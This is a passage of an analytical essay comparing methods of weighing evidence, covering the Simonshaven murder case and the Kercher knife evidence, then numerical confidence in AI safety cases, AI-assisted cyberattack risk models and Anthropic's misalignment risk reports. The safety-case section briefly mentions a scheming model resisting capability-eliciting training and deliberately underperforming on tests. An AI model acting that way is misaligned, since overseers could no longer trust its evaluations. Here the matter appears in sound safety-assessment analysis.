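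Fenton and colleagues therefore call the model "reasonably robust". But two people who disagree about a case usually disagree about more than one number. The final odds of guilt are about 2.8 to 1, and the 95% threshold corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, so three changes that each multiplied the odds by 1.9 would cross it.

The number of people in the wood is a bigger problem, because nobody had counted them. The network allowed for 10 people or more. If there were exactly 10, the probability of guilt rises to just over 95%, and Ed's acquittal becomes a conviction. After the workshop, three of the team and the legal scholar Christian Dahlman published a method for estimating the prior from the number of people with the opportunity to commit the crime. Fenton and colleagues think it would probably have given them a lower number than they used.

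Meester objected that the test varied the numbers but not the structure of the network. Dahlman had drawn an unpublished network of the same case that looked very different. The team tried the full range for each probability, so Meester is unfair to describe their test as covering only small changes, but he is right that it could not reveal a missing node or arrow. For instance, the team left out the evidence that the couple had recently been getting on better. They also assumed that an honest witness would be accurate, although judges who visited the car park found it hard to see from the road whether anybody was in a parked car.

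The network also allows only two killers, Ed and the man in the bushes. One workshop participant suggested that a criminal associate of Ed's might have been responsible, but the team left this out because the defence had not proposed it. Any evidence that the man in the bushes was not the killer therefore counts fully as evidence that Ed was, just as evidence against one cause of the sinking counted for the other when the judge in *The Popi M* considered only two.

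Even enforcing this choice between two killers proved difficult. Meester reports that the team told him they had knowingly used an incorrect, simplified method because they thought it made little difference. He could not check whether they were right.

Critics complain that the numbers are subjective. Fenton and colleagues reply that judges have to make the same judgements anyway, and that writing the numbers down lets others challenge them. Their paper supports this reply, because readers can see that the verdict depends on how many people were in the wood. The paper gives weaker support for the 74% figure.

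### Dahlman's likelihood ratios

Dahlman (2020), in *De-Biasing Legal Fact-Finders with Bayesian Thinking*, used Bayes' theorem without a network. Prakken and colleagues explain that he handled dependence between items of evidence in two ways. Sometimes he estimated the likelihood ratio of one item while taking an earlier item as given, and at other times he bundled related items and gave the bundle a single ratio. Both approaches are mathematically sound and easier to follow than a network, but a bundle doesn't show how the items inside it affect one another.

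Dahlman also concluded that the evidence fell short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. He faulted the courts for treating two hypotheses as the only possible ones, neglecting the dependence between items of evidence, and failing to ask how probable the evidence would be if Ed were innocent. Hampson's *Combatting Bayesian Criticism* turns warnings like these into a checklist of questions that judges can answer without numbers.

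Meester found the warnings convincing and thought the courts might well have overrated the evidence, but he objected to the figures. Dahlman estimated that one bundle of evidence was five times as likely if Ed was guilty as if he was not, and Meester asked why he had not chosen 2 or 25. The choice matters because errors in the ratios multiply, as they could in Alkemade's Breda calculation.

Probabilities assigned without a model can also be inconsistent. Suppose an analyst gives a claim a probability of 20%, but says it would be 80% if a witness is honest and 50% if she is not. These cannot all be right, because the overall probability must lie between 50% and 80%. A Bayesian network has an advantage over Dahlman's method here, because the software prevents this mistake by calculating the overall probability from the other two.

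The agreement between Dahlman and Fenton's team does not confirm either result. Dahlman did not use the opportunity-based prior that he had helped to develop. According to Prakken and colleagues, his probability of guilt might well have passed his threshold if he had. The choice of prior could therefore reverse both Bayesian results.

### Prakken's argument graph

In *An Argumentation-Based Analysis of the Simonshaven Case*, Prakken (2020) drew a graph of arguments without using probabilities. Each argument is a chain of inferences from the evidence, and other arguments can attack its premises, inferences or conclusion. He described the same kinds of attack in the Breda dispute.

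The main argument against Ed is that he had the opportunity, the means and a motive, that his guilt would explain several observations, and that there is no other plausible attacker. The defence disputes the last premise by arguing that Perry is a plausible attacker. The prosecution answers that nobody found traces of Perry and that his presence would not explain Ed's odd behaviour afterwards. Further arguments concern whether the defence's argument or the prosecution's answer is stronger.

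A computer can then list every consistent way of accepting some arguments and rejecting others. Prakken calls a conclusion "justified" if it is accepted in all of them and "defensible" if it is accepted only in some. The case against Ed holds if we accept the prosecution's answer about Perry but fails if we accept the defence's argument. Nothing in the graph forces either choice, so Ed's guilt is only defensible, and Prakken concludes that his analysis does not justify a conviction.

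The graph also shows what would change this result. To convict, a judge would have to decide whether the argument for Perry was strong enough to defeat the competing argument, whether the police had searched properly for traces of somebody else, and whether Perry's presence could explain how Ed behaved. These questions are more useful to the judge than the label "defensible" because they identify the reasons the verdict needs.

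The method also involves hidden choices. Prakken left out arguments he found unconvincing, including the possibility of an unknown attacker, and he doubts that another analyst would produce the same graph. An analyst using his method accepts what a witness says unless there is a specific reason for doubt, such as evidence of a lie, whereas a Bayesian has to ask from the start how likely the witness would be to say this if it were false. Prakken thinks judges may find his approach more natural, but it is safe only if witnesses are generally reliable.

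Di Bello (2019), in *Plausibility and Reasonable Doubt in the Simonshaven Case*, argues that Prakken's test for a conviction is too strict, because it is hard to imagine evidence so strong that no consistent set of choices could defeat the case for guilt. The obvious fix is to count only plausible sets of choices, but Prakken's method doesn't explain what makes a set plausible. Like a Wigmore chart, his graph shows where the doubts are but not how large they are.

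### Comparing whole stories

van Koppen and Mackor (2020), in *A Scenario Approach to the Simonshaven Case*, start from complete accounts of what happened. They ask how well each scenario explains the evidence, how detailed and coherent it is, and whether it has survived attempts to refute it. They also give credit to a scenario that correctly predicts something nobody knew at the time.

This last test matters in Simonshaven. Ed mentioned a man in the bushes on the first night, when it sounded like a desperate excuse, and the evidence about Perry emerged only after the trial. If Ed had made up the story after hearing about Perry, it would deserve much less credit, although it would fit the same facts. Meester lists the timing of a suspect's story among the things hard to put into a probability model. A Bayesian could include it by asking how likely a guilty man would be to invent such an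 attacker in advance, but neither Bayesian analysis focuses on that question. But rewarding early predictions may put pressure on suspects to speak when they have a right to remain silent.

Di Bello objects that the better story is not necessarily proved beyond reasonable doubt. The prosecution's account of Simonshaven was more detailed and fitted the evidence better, as even the defence might have admitted. But the defence only had to offer an account plausible enough to leave a reasonable doubt, and the scenario method has no standard for how plausible that is. The legal scholar Paul Roberts suggests in another commentary that the method might be most useful before trial, when investigators are still looking for evidence.

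Floris Bex combined scenarios with arguments, using more than 50 arguments to test one story of guilt and two of innocence. He found the story of guilt the best. Verheij (2019), in *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case With and Without Probabilities*, ranked possible combinations of events and evidence, with or without numbers. In his model, Ed's guilt was beyond reasonable doubt, but he was reconstructing the appeal court's reasoning and did not claim to judge the case himself.

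The different results do not show which method is best, because the analysts also selected different evidence and had different aims. Prakken and colleagues say that the exercise was not a controlled experiment. Separating the effect of the method from that of the analyst would require several teams per method, all working from the same file.

### Explanations or probabilities?

The American legal scholars Michael Pardo and Ronald Allen make a stronger claim for explanations. Their theory of relative plausibility holds that legal proof consists of comparing explanations, and that this comparison isn't a rough substitute for a calculation. In a civil case, the court should choose the best available account. In a criminal case, it should convict only if there is a plausible account of guilt and no plausible account of innocence.

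Their view fits psychological research by Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, which suggests that people organise a mass of evidence into stories. Very little of that evidence comes with a usable probability, so a judge who has to supply dozens of probabilities may be less reliable than one who compares two accounts.

Relative plausibility also avoids a puzzle about the civil standard of proof. Suppose a claimant must prove both that a driver was careless and that the carelessness caused an injury. If each has an independent probability of 60%, each passes the 50% threshold, but the probability that both are true is 36%. Requiring more than 50% for the two together would make a claim harder to win because the law divided it into more parts. A court that compares the claimant's whole story with the defendant's does not have to choose between applying the threshold to each part and applying it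 to the whole claim.

In Simonshaven, the theory would replace the argument over 74% and 95% with the question of whether Ed's account was plausible, which is close to what the appeal court asked.

Bayesians can reply that comparing explanations still requires something like a prior. Prakken gives the example of smoke, which a fire and a smoke machine would explain equally well. We usually infer a fire because fires are the more common cause. A court that compares only how well two stories fit the evidence ignores how likely each story was to begin with, and even an unlikely story, such as a conspiracy theory, can fit the evidence perfectly.

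The better of two stories may still be improbable, as Hunt and Mostyn pointed out with the claimant whose account is 40% likely. In the example of the careless driver, the 36% is correct, and avoiding the calculation doesn't make the claim more likely. Somebody also has to decide when a story is plausible enough to prevent a conviction. Di Bello cites Pardo and Allen for treating plausibility as a basic idea that nobody can analyse further, but presents this as a last resort. If judges cannot say what they mean by plausible, an appeal court will find it hard to check whether they applied the standard correctly.

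Pardo and Allen probably give the better description of what courts do. The Bayesian reply is stronger as a warning about how comparing stories can go wrong, and a judge can act on that warning without calculating anything.

### Averaging rival models

Fenton's team had trouble fitting the prosecution's and defence's stories into one network. Neil, Fenton and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling competing legal arguments using Bayesian model comparison and averaging*, propose giving each side its own network. The judge or jury gives each model a starting probability and then adjusts it according to how well the model predicted the facts:

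weight of a model = starting probability × probability of the facts under that model, divided by the total for all the models

probability of guilt = sum, over the models, of weight × probability of guilt in that model

In an invented murder case, the prosecution has an eyewitness, a DNA match and an earlier threat, while the defendant's partner says they were at the cinema. The prosecution's model starts with a probability of 80% and the defence's with 20%. The facts have a probability of 0.33 under the prosecution's model and 0.05 under the defence's, so the models' updated probabilities are about 96% and 4%. Guilt is almost certain under the prosecution's model and almost ruled out under the defence's, so its overall probability is also about 96%.

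Cross-examination then reveals that the defendant often visited the scene, which would explain his DNA, and that the eyewitness had failed to pick him out at an identity parade. Video from the cinema appears to show him there. The probability of the facts falls to 0.00001 under the prosecution's model and rises to 0.09 under the defence's, and the probability of guilt drops below 0.1%. Much of this fall comes from the single judgement that such a video had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of existing if the prosecution was right.

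The method uses Bayesian reasoning to compare whole explanations, even when their models disagree about what caused what. But it penalises the defence for silence. In the example, each fact that a side ignores gets a probability of one half, so the defence's model loses weight for every point it does not answer, even though the prosecution has the burden of proof and the defence is entitled to leave points unanswered. Neil and colleagues suggest that the judge could make allowances when there are good reasons for silence.

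They also admit that the calculation means little if both models are wrong. They consider adding a third, "not proven" model, but have no rule for choosing its starting probability. A single network that combined both sides' arguments gave a similar answer, about 0.3%. Because the case is invented, this agreement can't show that either calculation is right.

### Three graphs of one knife

*A comparison of graphical methods in the case of the murder of Meredith Kercher* (Dawid, Dotto and colleagues, 2024) applies different kinds of graph to the same evidence. Kercher, a British student, was murdered in Perugia in 2007. A court convicted her flatmate Amanda Knox and Knox's boyfriend Raffaele Sollecito in 2009, and after several further rulings Italy's highest court cleared them in 2015. The comparison uses only the record of the first trial and considers only whether a kitchen knife from Sollecito's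 flat fitted the wounds. It leaves out the disputed DNA evidence.

The team that drew the Wigmore chart first listed 49 items about the knife and the wounds. Twenty of them had no bearing on whether the knife fitted the wounds, including Knox's statements about cooking with it. Nothing on the list directly supported the claim that this knife had killed Kercher, so the team had to replace it with the weaker claim that the knife was consistent with her wounds, as many other knives would have been.

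The chart also showed that a defence expert's argument was missing a step. He had said that the knife entered the larger wound two or three times, but had not explained why this mattered. To connect his statement to the question, the team had to add the proposition that the real weapon was smaller than Sollecito's knife.

The Bayesian network brought out a different connection, between the width of Sollecito's knife and the number of knives used. Several experts, including one from the prosecution's side, thought that his knife was too wide for the smaller wound. Whether this clears the knife depends on whether the killer used one knife or two. If the killer used only one, and Sollecito's knife could not have made the smaller wound, then it did not make the larger one either. In the network, the node for whether there was one knife or two, together with the nodes for whether the killer used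 Sollecito's knife and whether it caused the larger wound, determines whether it caused the smaller one. The team suggested, as an example, that an expert would support the single-knife theory with probability 0.9 if it was true and 0.2 if it was false, and they admitted that such figures are rather arbitrary.

The remaining method, a chain event graph, follows events in time. In a simple version, an attacker uses either this knife or another one, then either throws it away or cleans it and puts it in a drawer. That gives four paths, each a possible story. If the choice of knife doesn't affect what the attacker does next, the graph merges the two points where the attacker makes the second decision. The probability of a story is the product of the probabilities along its path. The graph handles rival stories with different events more easily than a Bayesian network does, but it quickly becomes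 very large.

Dawid and colleagues conclude that Wigmore charts suit lawyers, Bayesian networks suit forensic scientists, and chain event graphs suit the police. This is a reasonable judgement about what each graph displays, but a different team built each one, and the conclusion comes from building the graphs, not from watching lawyers, scientists or police officers use them.

Wigmore charts have been available to lawyers for more than a century, but there is little sign that courts use them to decide cases. The best-known examples come from scholars studying closed cases, such as Joseph Kadane and David Schum's analysis of the evidence against Sacco and Vanzetti, two anarchists executed in Massachusetts in 1927. These studies don't show whether the charts lead to better verdicts.

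### Crimes with a known answer

Real cases make poor tests because nobody can look up who was guilty. Neil and colleagues accept that their example is very far from a serious validation. Simulated crimes avoid this problem. A programmer writes rules for how imaginary people move, steal, leave traces and report what they see, then runs the program many times. The program records who committed each crime, so the right probability of guilt can be found by counting across the runs.

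Suppose that in 500 simulated burglaries a witness names the suspect and a shoe mark matches, and that the suspect is guilty in 400 of them. The probability of guilt given that evidence is then 80%. If an analyst's network gives 95%, the analyst can look for the error by replacing the estimated probabilities with frequencies counted in the simulation. If the network now gives 80%, the estimates were wrong. If it still gives 95%, the structure is probably wrong, perhaps because the witness saw the shoes before naming the suspect and the network has no arrow linking the shoes to the identification.

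Such a test could settle part of the dispute between Meester and Fenton's team, because several analysts could model the same simulated crime and compare their answers with the true one. It could not show how many people were in the wood at Simonshaven, or how often a guilty husband blames a stranger. The simulation also contains only the suspects and causes the programmer thought of, so an analyst who overlooked the same possibilities as the programmer would still pass.

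## A cyber-misuse safety case and the attempt to put numbers on it

A safety case concerns harm that has not happened yet, so its probabilities are even harder to check than those in a closed murder case. One published AI safety argument is detailed enough that outsiders have tried to put numbers on it. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out how a developer could argue that a model is too poor at hacking to pose an unacceptable risk. They left blanks for a real model's test results, so the template explains how an inability argument works without showing that any particular system is safe.

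### From a broad claim to a hacking exercise

The top claim is that deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Two subclaims support it. The first is that, even without safeguards, the system would not "uplift" attackers who use known methods (make them more capable). The second is that the system poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

For known methods, the developer lists "risk models", each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, someone with technical skills but no hacking expertise uses the system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer must show that the system would not raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". Goemans and colleagues start with the easiest attacks because a system that can't help with those is unlikely to be dangerous with harder ones. They acknowledge that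 future work should also cover attackers who use AI to launch more attacks without becoming more skilled.

Testers then give the system "capture the flag" exercises, in which it has to find a piece of text hidden in a practice computer. If it scores no higher than an apprentice would, the developer concludes that it could not provide the uplift. This conclusion depends on further claims, and Goemans and colleagues name eight defeaters for them and for the subclaim about new attacks:

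| Claim | Evidence | Defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| The developer chose the right risk models | Outside review | Governments may keep serious methods of attack secret |
| The exercises and pass marks reflect real attacks | Expert opinion and trials with people of known skill | Testers may choose exercises the system does badly; combined scores may miss real abilities |
| The tests drew out the system's full ability | Test records, extra training on similar tasks and a watch on rival techniques | Others may have better techniques; hostile states may have better training data; a scheming model might resist the extra training |
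| New kinds of attack pose no risk | Monitoring, a plan for revising the safety case and an emergency plan for taking the system offline | Harm may come too fast; the developer may be reluctant to withdraw its product |

The template also assumes, without evidence, that some of its lists are complete. For example, it says a system might score below its true ability only because the testers did a poor job or because the system deliberately underperformed. If there is another important reason, the argument fails in the same way as the elimination of causes in *The Popi M*.

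The subclaim about new attacks has a different gap. Feakins and colleagues object that the template puts evidence directly under this subclaim, with no argument to connect them. The evidence is monitoring and an emergency plan, which help a developer respond to a new kind of attack but do not show that there is no risk of one. It would better support the weaker claim that the developer would stop such an attack before it did unacceptable harm.

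### Fifty copies of one forecaster

Goemans and colleagues declined to set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, because it would suggest a rigour that nobody could yet achieve. But they thought giving each claim a probability might make the safety case more accurate. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried this using Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and assessing safety cases. Assessors first check the logic of the argument, then look for defeaters, and only then consider probabilities.

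To get probabilities, Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. They replaced the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, assigned to roles such as economist or policy analyst. The panel answered each question up to five times, stopping early if the standard deviation of its answers fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure was an average weighted towards the panellists whose answers changed least between rounds.

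The researchers tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often events happened. However, calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. If 30% of the events on a list happen, someone who answers "30%" to every question is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

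The panel then estimated how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold. Its estimates were between 62% and 73% for seven of them, and 19% for the eighth, the possibility that a scheming model would get around the extra training. Across ten runs, the standard deviation for each defeater was only 4 to 7 percentage points. This shows that the method is repeatable, but the estimates could still be wrong, because fifty copies of one model learned from the same data and are likely to share its mistakes, like fifty witnesses who all heard the story from Anna.

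If these figures were taken literally, the safety case would fail. The most probable defeater has a 73% chance of holding, so the chance that none of them holds is at most 27%, regardless of how the eight are related. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to fix most of these problems before deployment. They suggest using the estimates to decide what to investigate first, starting with defeaters that are likely to hold, would do the most damage and are easy to check.

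### Seven components at 99.3%

Barrett and colleagues made up figures to show how a calculation would work for one small part of the argument, the claim that the developer could detect a new kind of attack and take the system offline within seven days. They divided this claim into three subclaims: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five days, and the company takes the system offline within one more day. They did not use the panel's estimates in their calculation of overall confidence.

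Each subclaim rests on an item of evidence and a "side-claim", a condition that must hold for the evidence to support the subclaim. For example, a successful shutdown drill is good evidence only if the drill resembles a real emergency. A seventh component is the side-claim that the three stages follow one another without delay.

With the invented figures, confidence in the three subclaims was 48%, 81% and 56%. Assurance 2.0 then offered two ways to combine them. The product method multiplies the confidences:

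0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 ≈ 0.22

Including the seventh component reduces this to about 20%. The other method adds the doubts, where doubt is 100% minus confidence. Here the doubts of 52%, 19% and 44% add up to 115%, so the minimum confidence the method guarantees is zero.

Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from a target of 95%. If all seven components have equal confidence, each needs about 99.3%, whichever method we use:

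multiplying confidences: 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.952

adding doubts: 1 − 7 × 0.007 = 0.951

The results are close because the two methods differ only in how they treat several components failing together, which is rare when each doubt is small. Adding the doubts does not require independence, although Barrett and colleagues describe both methods as assuming it, because the chance that at least one component fails can never exceed the sum of their individual chances. If the seven figures are right, the true confidence is therefore at least 95.1%, and it could be as high as 99.3% if the components tend to fail together.

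In *People v Collins* and *R v Clark*, wrongly assuming independence made the prosecution's case look stronger than it was. In this safety case, the same error would usually make the developer's case look weaker than it is, because a shared budget or team makes the components more likely to succeed or fail together. Multiplying the confidences in them then gives an overall confidence that is too low, which is safer than one that is too high.

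The harder problem is reaching 99.3% confidence in each component. Few people could be so sure that executives would shut down a profitable product within a day. A complete safety case also has far more than seven components, and with 50 independent components at 99.3%, overall confidence falls to about 70%. If the standard for the seven-component fragment were 99.9% instead of 95%, the doubt about each component could be no more than about 1 in 7,000.

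Both methods also penalise thoroughness. Every new subclaim carries some doubt, so a developer who spells out an assumption gets a lower score than one who leaves it out.

### Why a claim has several subclaims

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (December 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending these two calculations for general use. They had found that confidence at the top of a large argument always comes out very low and hardly depends on how the argument works. The first step in their new method is to ask why a claim has several subclaims.

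Subclaims are *diverse* if they support the same claim in different ways. Suppose that testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and that an automated analysis of the code gives 90%. If their errors are independent, the claim remains in doubt only where both methods fall short, so we multiply the doubts:

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

Confidence is then 99.5%. But this calculation may repeat the mistake in *R v Clark*, because a shared cause can make the chance of both methods failing much higher than the product of their separate chances. If there is a 2% chance that a misread specification has caused both methods to fail, and their other errors are independent, the doubt is about 2.2%, more than four times the original 0.5%.

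Bloomfield and Rushby allow for this by multiplying the result by their confidence in a side-claim that the two methods are diverse. If that confidence is 90%, the final figure is 89.5%. This seems too low, since testing alone gave 95%. If the methods are not diverse, the analysis may add nothing, but it should not make the test results less convincing.

*Partitioned* subclaims each cover a separate part of the problem. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone, and 10% from everything else, including both together. With 90%, 95% and 80% confidence in the corresponding subclaims, the weighted average is 90.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest this calculation for arguments that divide a system into components, but there it can overstate confidence. If a system needs two components and we are 90% sure that each works, the average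 is 90%, but the probability that both work could be as low as 80%.

A subclaim is *contained* in another if it removes only doubts that the other already removes. The combined confidence is therefore the higher of their two individual confidences.

*Cumulative* subclaims are all necessary, and each assumes that the earlier ones hold. In Barrett and colleagues' shutdown example, which Bloomfield and Rushby use, the plan to revise the safety case matters only if monitoring has detected an attack, and the decision to go offline depends on both. Multiplying is correct here, provided that each figure is the probability that a stage succeeds if the earlier ones did. The result is still 22%, so the new method does not raise confidence in this part of the safety case.

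To strengthen the evidence, Barrett and colleagues suggest monitoring both criminal chat groups and reports from companies' security teams. If each source gave 48% confidence in detection and their failures were independent, together they would give 73%, raising confidence in the whole chain from 22% to 33%.

The choice of category can matter more than the figures. Bloomfield and Rushby apply each formula to three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%:

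| How the subclaims are related | Calculation | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| All necessary, dependence unknown | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | At least 55% |
| All necessary and independent | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 61% |
| Cumulative | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 76% |
| Partitioned, with equal weights | Average of the three | 85% |
| Contained | Highest of the three | 90% |
| Diverse | 1 − (0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20) | 99.7% |

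In the cumulative row, 89% and 95% are the confidence in the second and third subclaims if the earlier ones hold. The doubt falls from 45% in the top row to 0.3% in the bottom row, so a developer who wants a high confidence figure has a strong incentive to call the subclaims diverse.

### Why logic comes first

Bloomfield and Rushby insist on checking the logic first because a high average confidence can hide a fatal flaw. The safety researchers Graydon and Holloway had shown this in a review of 12 earlier methods for calculating confidence. In one of their counterexamples, a claim rests on many strong subclaims and one very weak one. If 19 subclaims have a confidence of 95% and the twentieth has 5%, the average is 90.5%. Assessors who relied on that average could accept a system even though one of its necessary safeguards almost certainly does not work.

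Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 would stop this argument before anyone calculated an average. Every subclaim must be true for the argument to be sound, and no assessor would accept a subclaim with a confidence of 5%.

This answers the extreme case but is less convincing for milder ones. Suppose assessors accept one subclaim at 70% and the other 19 at 99%. The average is about 97.6%, which hides the weak subclaim almost as well. Bloomfield and Rushby say that looking at the individual figures should expose it. They are right, and this is a reason to publish all the figures, since the final one alone would not reveal the problem.

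Graydon and Holloway also built a counterexample around a list of hazards. When they cut confidence in the list's completeness from 85% to 0.01%, a method proposed by other researchers reduced confidence in the system's safety only from 89.5% to 86.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby's method does much better because it multiplies by confidence in the list, so the same change reduces the result from 76.5% to almost zero.

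More broadly, Graydon and Holloway complained that the inventors of these methods usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing them in experiments or on past cases. According to Barrett and colleagues, Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods "require further validation" before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system. Bloomfield and Rushby's reply addresses the counterexamples but does not provide that validation. Barrett and colleagues also cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases, of whom 13 had a negative view of numerical confidence and only one had a positive view.

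Bloomfield and Rushby give historical examples for and against putting numbers on risk. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, American decision-makers interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, and a number might have prevented the misunderstanding. Before the Challenger shuttle disaster in 1986, managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers had serious concerns about how seals would behave in the cold.

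They also show how a confidence figure can improve an estimate of risk:

overall risk = confidence × risk if the argument is right + doubt × risk if the argument is wrong

Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster is 1 in 10,000 if a safety case's argument is right and 1 in 100 if it is wrong. With 95% confidence in the argument, the overall chance is about 6 in 10,000. Most of that comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong, so checking the argument would help more than making the system safer under the existing argument. Similarly, the possible laboratory error in *R v Adams* mattered more than the rarity of the DNA profile.

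### Networks for tangled evidence

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend Bayesian networks for steps whose subclaims depend on one another in complicated ways. Their example is a claim that software is correct because it passed its tests. The programmers and the people who define the expected test results work from the same specification. If it is wrong, the software and the expected results may both be wrong, and the tests may not reveal the error. An ordinary safety argument puts the specification, the expected results and the actual results on separate branches, while a network can show that they share a source.

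In the example, the software has a 98.5% chance of being correct before anyone tests it. Passing the tests raises this to 99.5%, but the tests are weak evidence. Correct software passes 98.5% of the time, and Bloomfield and Rushby report that faulty software passes 33% of the time, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of only about 3. The probabilities printed in their report imply that faulty software would pass about 14% of the time, which would raise the ratio to about 7, but most of the final confidence would still come from the prior.

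They say they plucked the inputs "from the air", and that the relationships matter more than the values. The network showed that the answer key was a weak point. The reported chance of passing faulty software fell from 33% to 13% if someone first checked that the specification was clear enough to test. But software cannot produce such a network automatically from a safety argument, because the argument does not record the dependencies. An analyst has to work them out, and two analysts may disagree, as they did about the Simonshaven killing.

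### Counting ransomware gangs

Other researchers use Bayesian networks to estimate the harm itself. SaferAI, a research organisation, led a project that modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to spying by governments. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate the expected damage from each kind:

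yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

In one model, criminal gangs break into companies with roughly 75 to 250 employees, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. Without AI, the best estimate is that 10 gangs each make 200 attempts a year, for a total of 2,000. The estimates are very uncertain, ranging from 1 to 40 gangs and from 75 to 500 attempts each.

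To get the figure of 10, the researchers started with about 200 suitably skilled gangs. They estimated that 40% attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw. Multiplying gives about 9, which they rounded up. But the percentages come from different sources, and most describe ransomware attacks in general. If gangs that attack smaller companies prefer simpler methods, the percentages are not independent and multiplying them gives the wrong answer, as in *People v Collins*. Unlike the prosecutor in that case, the researchers published their sources and gave a wide range for their estimate.

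The network then links each factor to the hardest hacking task that an AI system can complete in two standard sets of tests. Experts estimate, for example, how many more gangs would be active if criminals had a system that could solve a given task. For each stage of an attack, they estimate the chance of success if the previous stage succeeded. A computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of yearly damage.

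Small changes can produce a large increase in total damage because the formula multiplies them. If AI increased the number of gangs by 50%, attempts by 20%, the success rate by 50% and damage by 20%, total damage would more than triple. Reviewers using the cyber template could miss such an increase because the template focuses on a large gain in one attacker's skill.

With the best AI systems available in October 2025, estimated damage rose in seven of the nine risk models. It fell for spying by governments and for ransomware attacks on large companies, but part of this fall came from how the estimates were made. Language models made most of them, and often gave narrower ranges than the researchers had used for attacks without AI. The narrower ranges left out some of the rare, very large losses that had pushed up the average.

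Only the ransomware model for smaller companies had estimates from human experts. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine gave estimates. For the same model, the researchers also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as high as Claude's. Barrett and colleagues had asked their panel only for probabilities, on which language models and people seem to agree most. Even when they agree, they could all be far from the truth, as Murray and colleagues say of their human experts.

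Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. They published the figures to help experts see where they disagree with one another, and Fenton's team defended its model of the Simonshaven case in the same way. Murray's models assume that criminals have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders do not improve their methods. They also leave out entirely new kinds of attack, so they cannot be used to put a number on the template's second subclaim.

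The test results they cite also show how quickly an inability argument can stop being true. In 2024, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises. A year later, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55%. Models have improved further since then, so developers can hardly argue that the strongest ones are safe because they are bad at hacking.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out SaferAI's general approach. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, discusses that approach alongside a framework that uses a Bayesian network to set limits on acceptable risk. Such a limit could serve as the numerical standard for a safety case, which Goemans and colleagues left out, but only if people trusted the estimates used to set the limit.

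### What safety engineers find missing

Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases have a more basic problem than missing numbers. In safety engineering, engineers start by listing hazards, or possible sources of harm. They try to remove each hazard, then reduce the risk from those that remain, and record what they did. The safety case explains why this was enough, and its authors update it until the system is retired.

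The cyber template, like the other AI safety cases that Feakins and colleagues criticise, starts with a finished model. It includes little about decisions that made the model more or less dangerous, such as what to include in its training data. In their example, a developer might first try to remove information about chemical and biological weapons from the training data, then train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and then add further safeguards. In the safety case, the developer would present evidence for each step and say what risk remained.

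Somebody must then take responsibility for accepting that risk. British safety law generally requires companies to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". They may stop when the burden of further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A developer that found its model safe enough in tests would still have to explain why it had not taken another reasonable precaution, and none of the confidence calculations address that.

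Feakins and colleagues also object to separate safety cases for training and deployment, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at the other. They disagree with a suggestion by AI researchers that evidence about a company's safety culture matters mainly for weaker systems. They think it may matter more for powerful systems that nobody fully understands. For example, the template's emergency plan works only if managers are willing to use it.

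Part of this criticism is unfair to Goemans and colleagues, who said that they were covering only the decision to deploy and that earlier decisions also needed assurance. Feakins and colleagues' alternative is also only a sketch. Their example argument about weapons information and deceptive models uses evidence from development, deployment and later monitoring, but they did not apply it to a real system. They expect many of safety engineering's quantitative methods to work poorly on AI because its behaviour is hard to predict. Industries such as car manufacturing have agreed standards for how much assurance a given hazard requires, but AI developers do not yet have such a standard.

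## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

The cyber template has blanks where a real model's test results would go. Anthropic writes risk reports about its own models, and METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates advanced AI systems, reviews parts of them. In August 2026 Anthropic argued that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low. Misalignment means pursuing goals or behaving in ways that a model's developers did not intend. METR tended to agree, but mainly because it thought the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. It did not think the report could confidently rule out misalignment.

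The series began in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, which put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible".

### The argument as a chart

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as of 15 July 2026, mainly Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. The argument about misalignment has eight numbered claims:

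| Claim | What Anthropic bases it on |
|---|---|
| **Top claim:** the risk of catastrophe from misalignment is low | The eight claims below and an assessment of each specific route to catastrophe |
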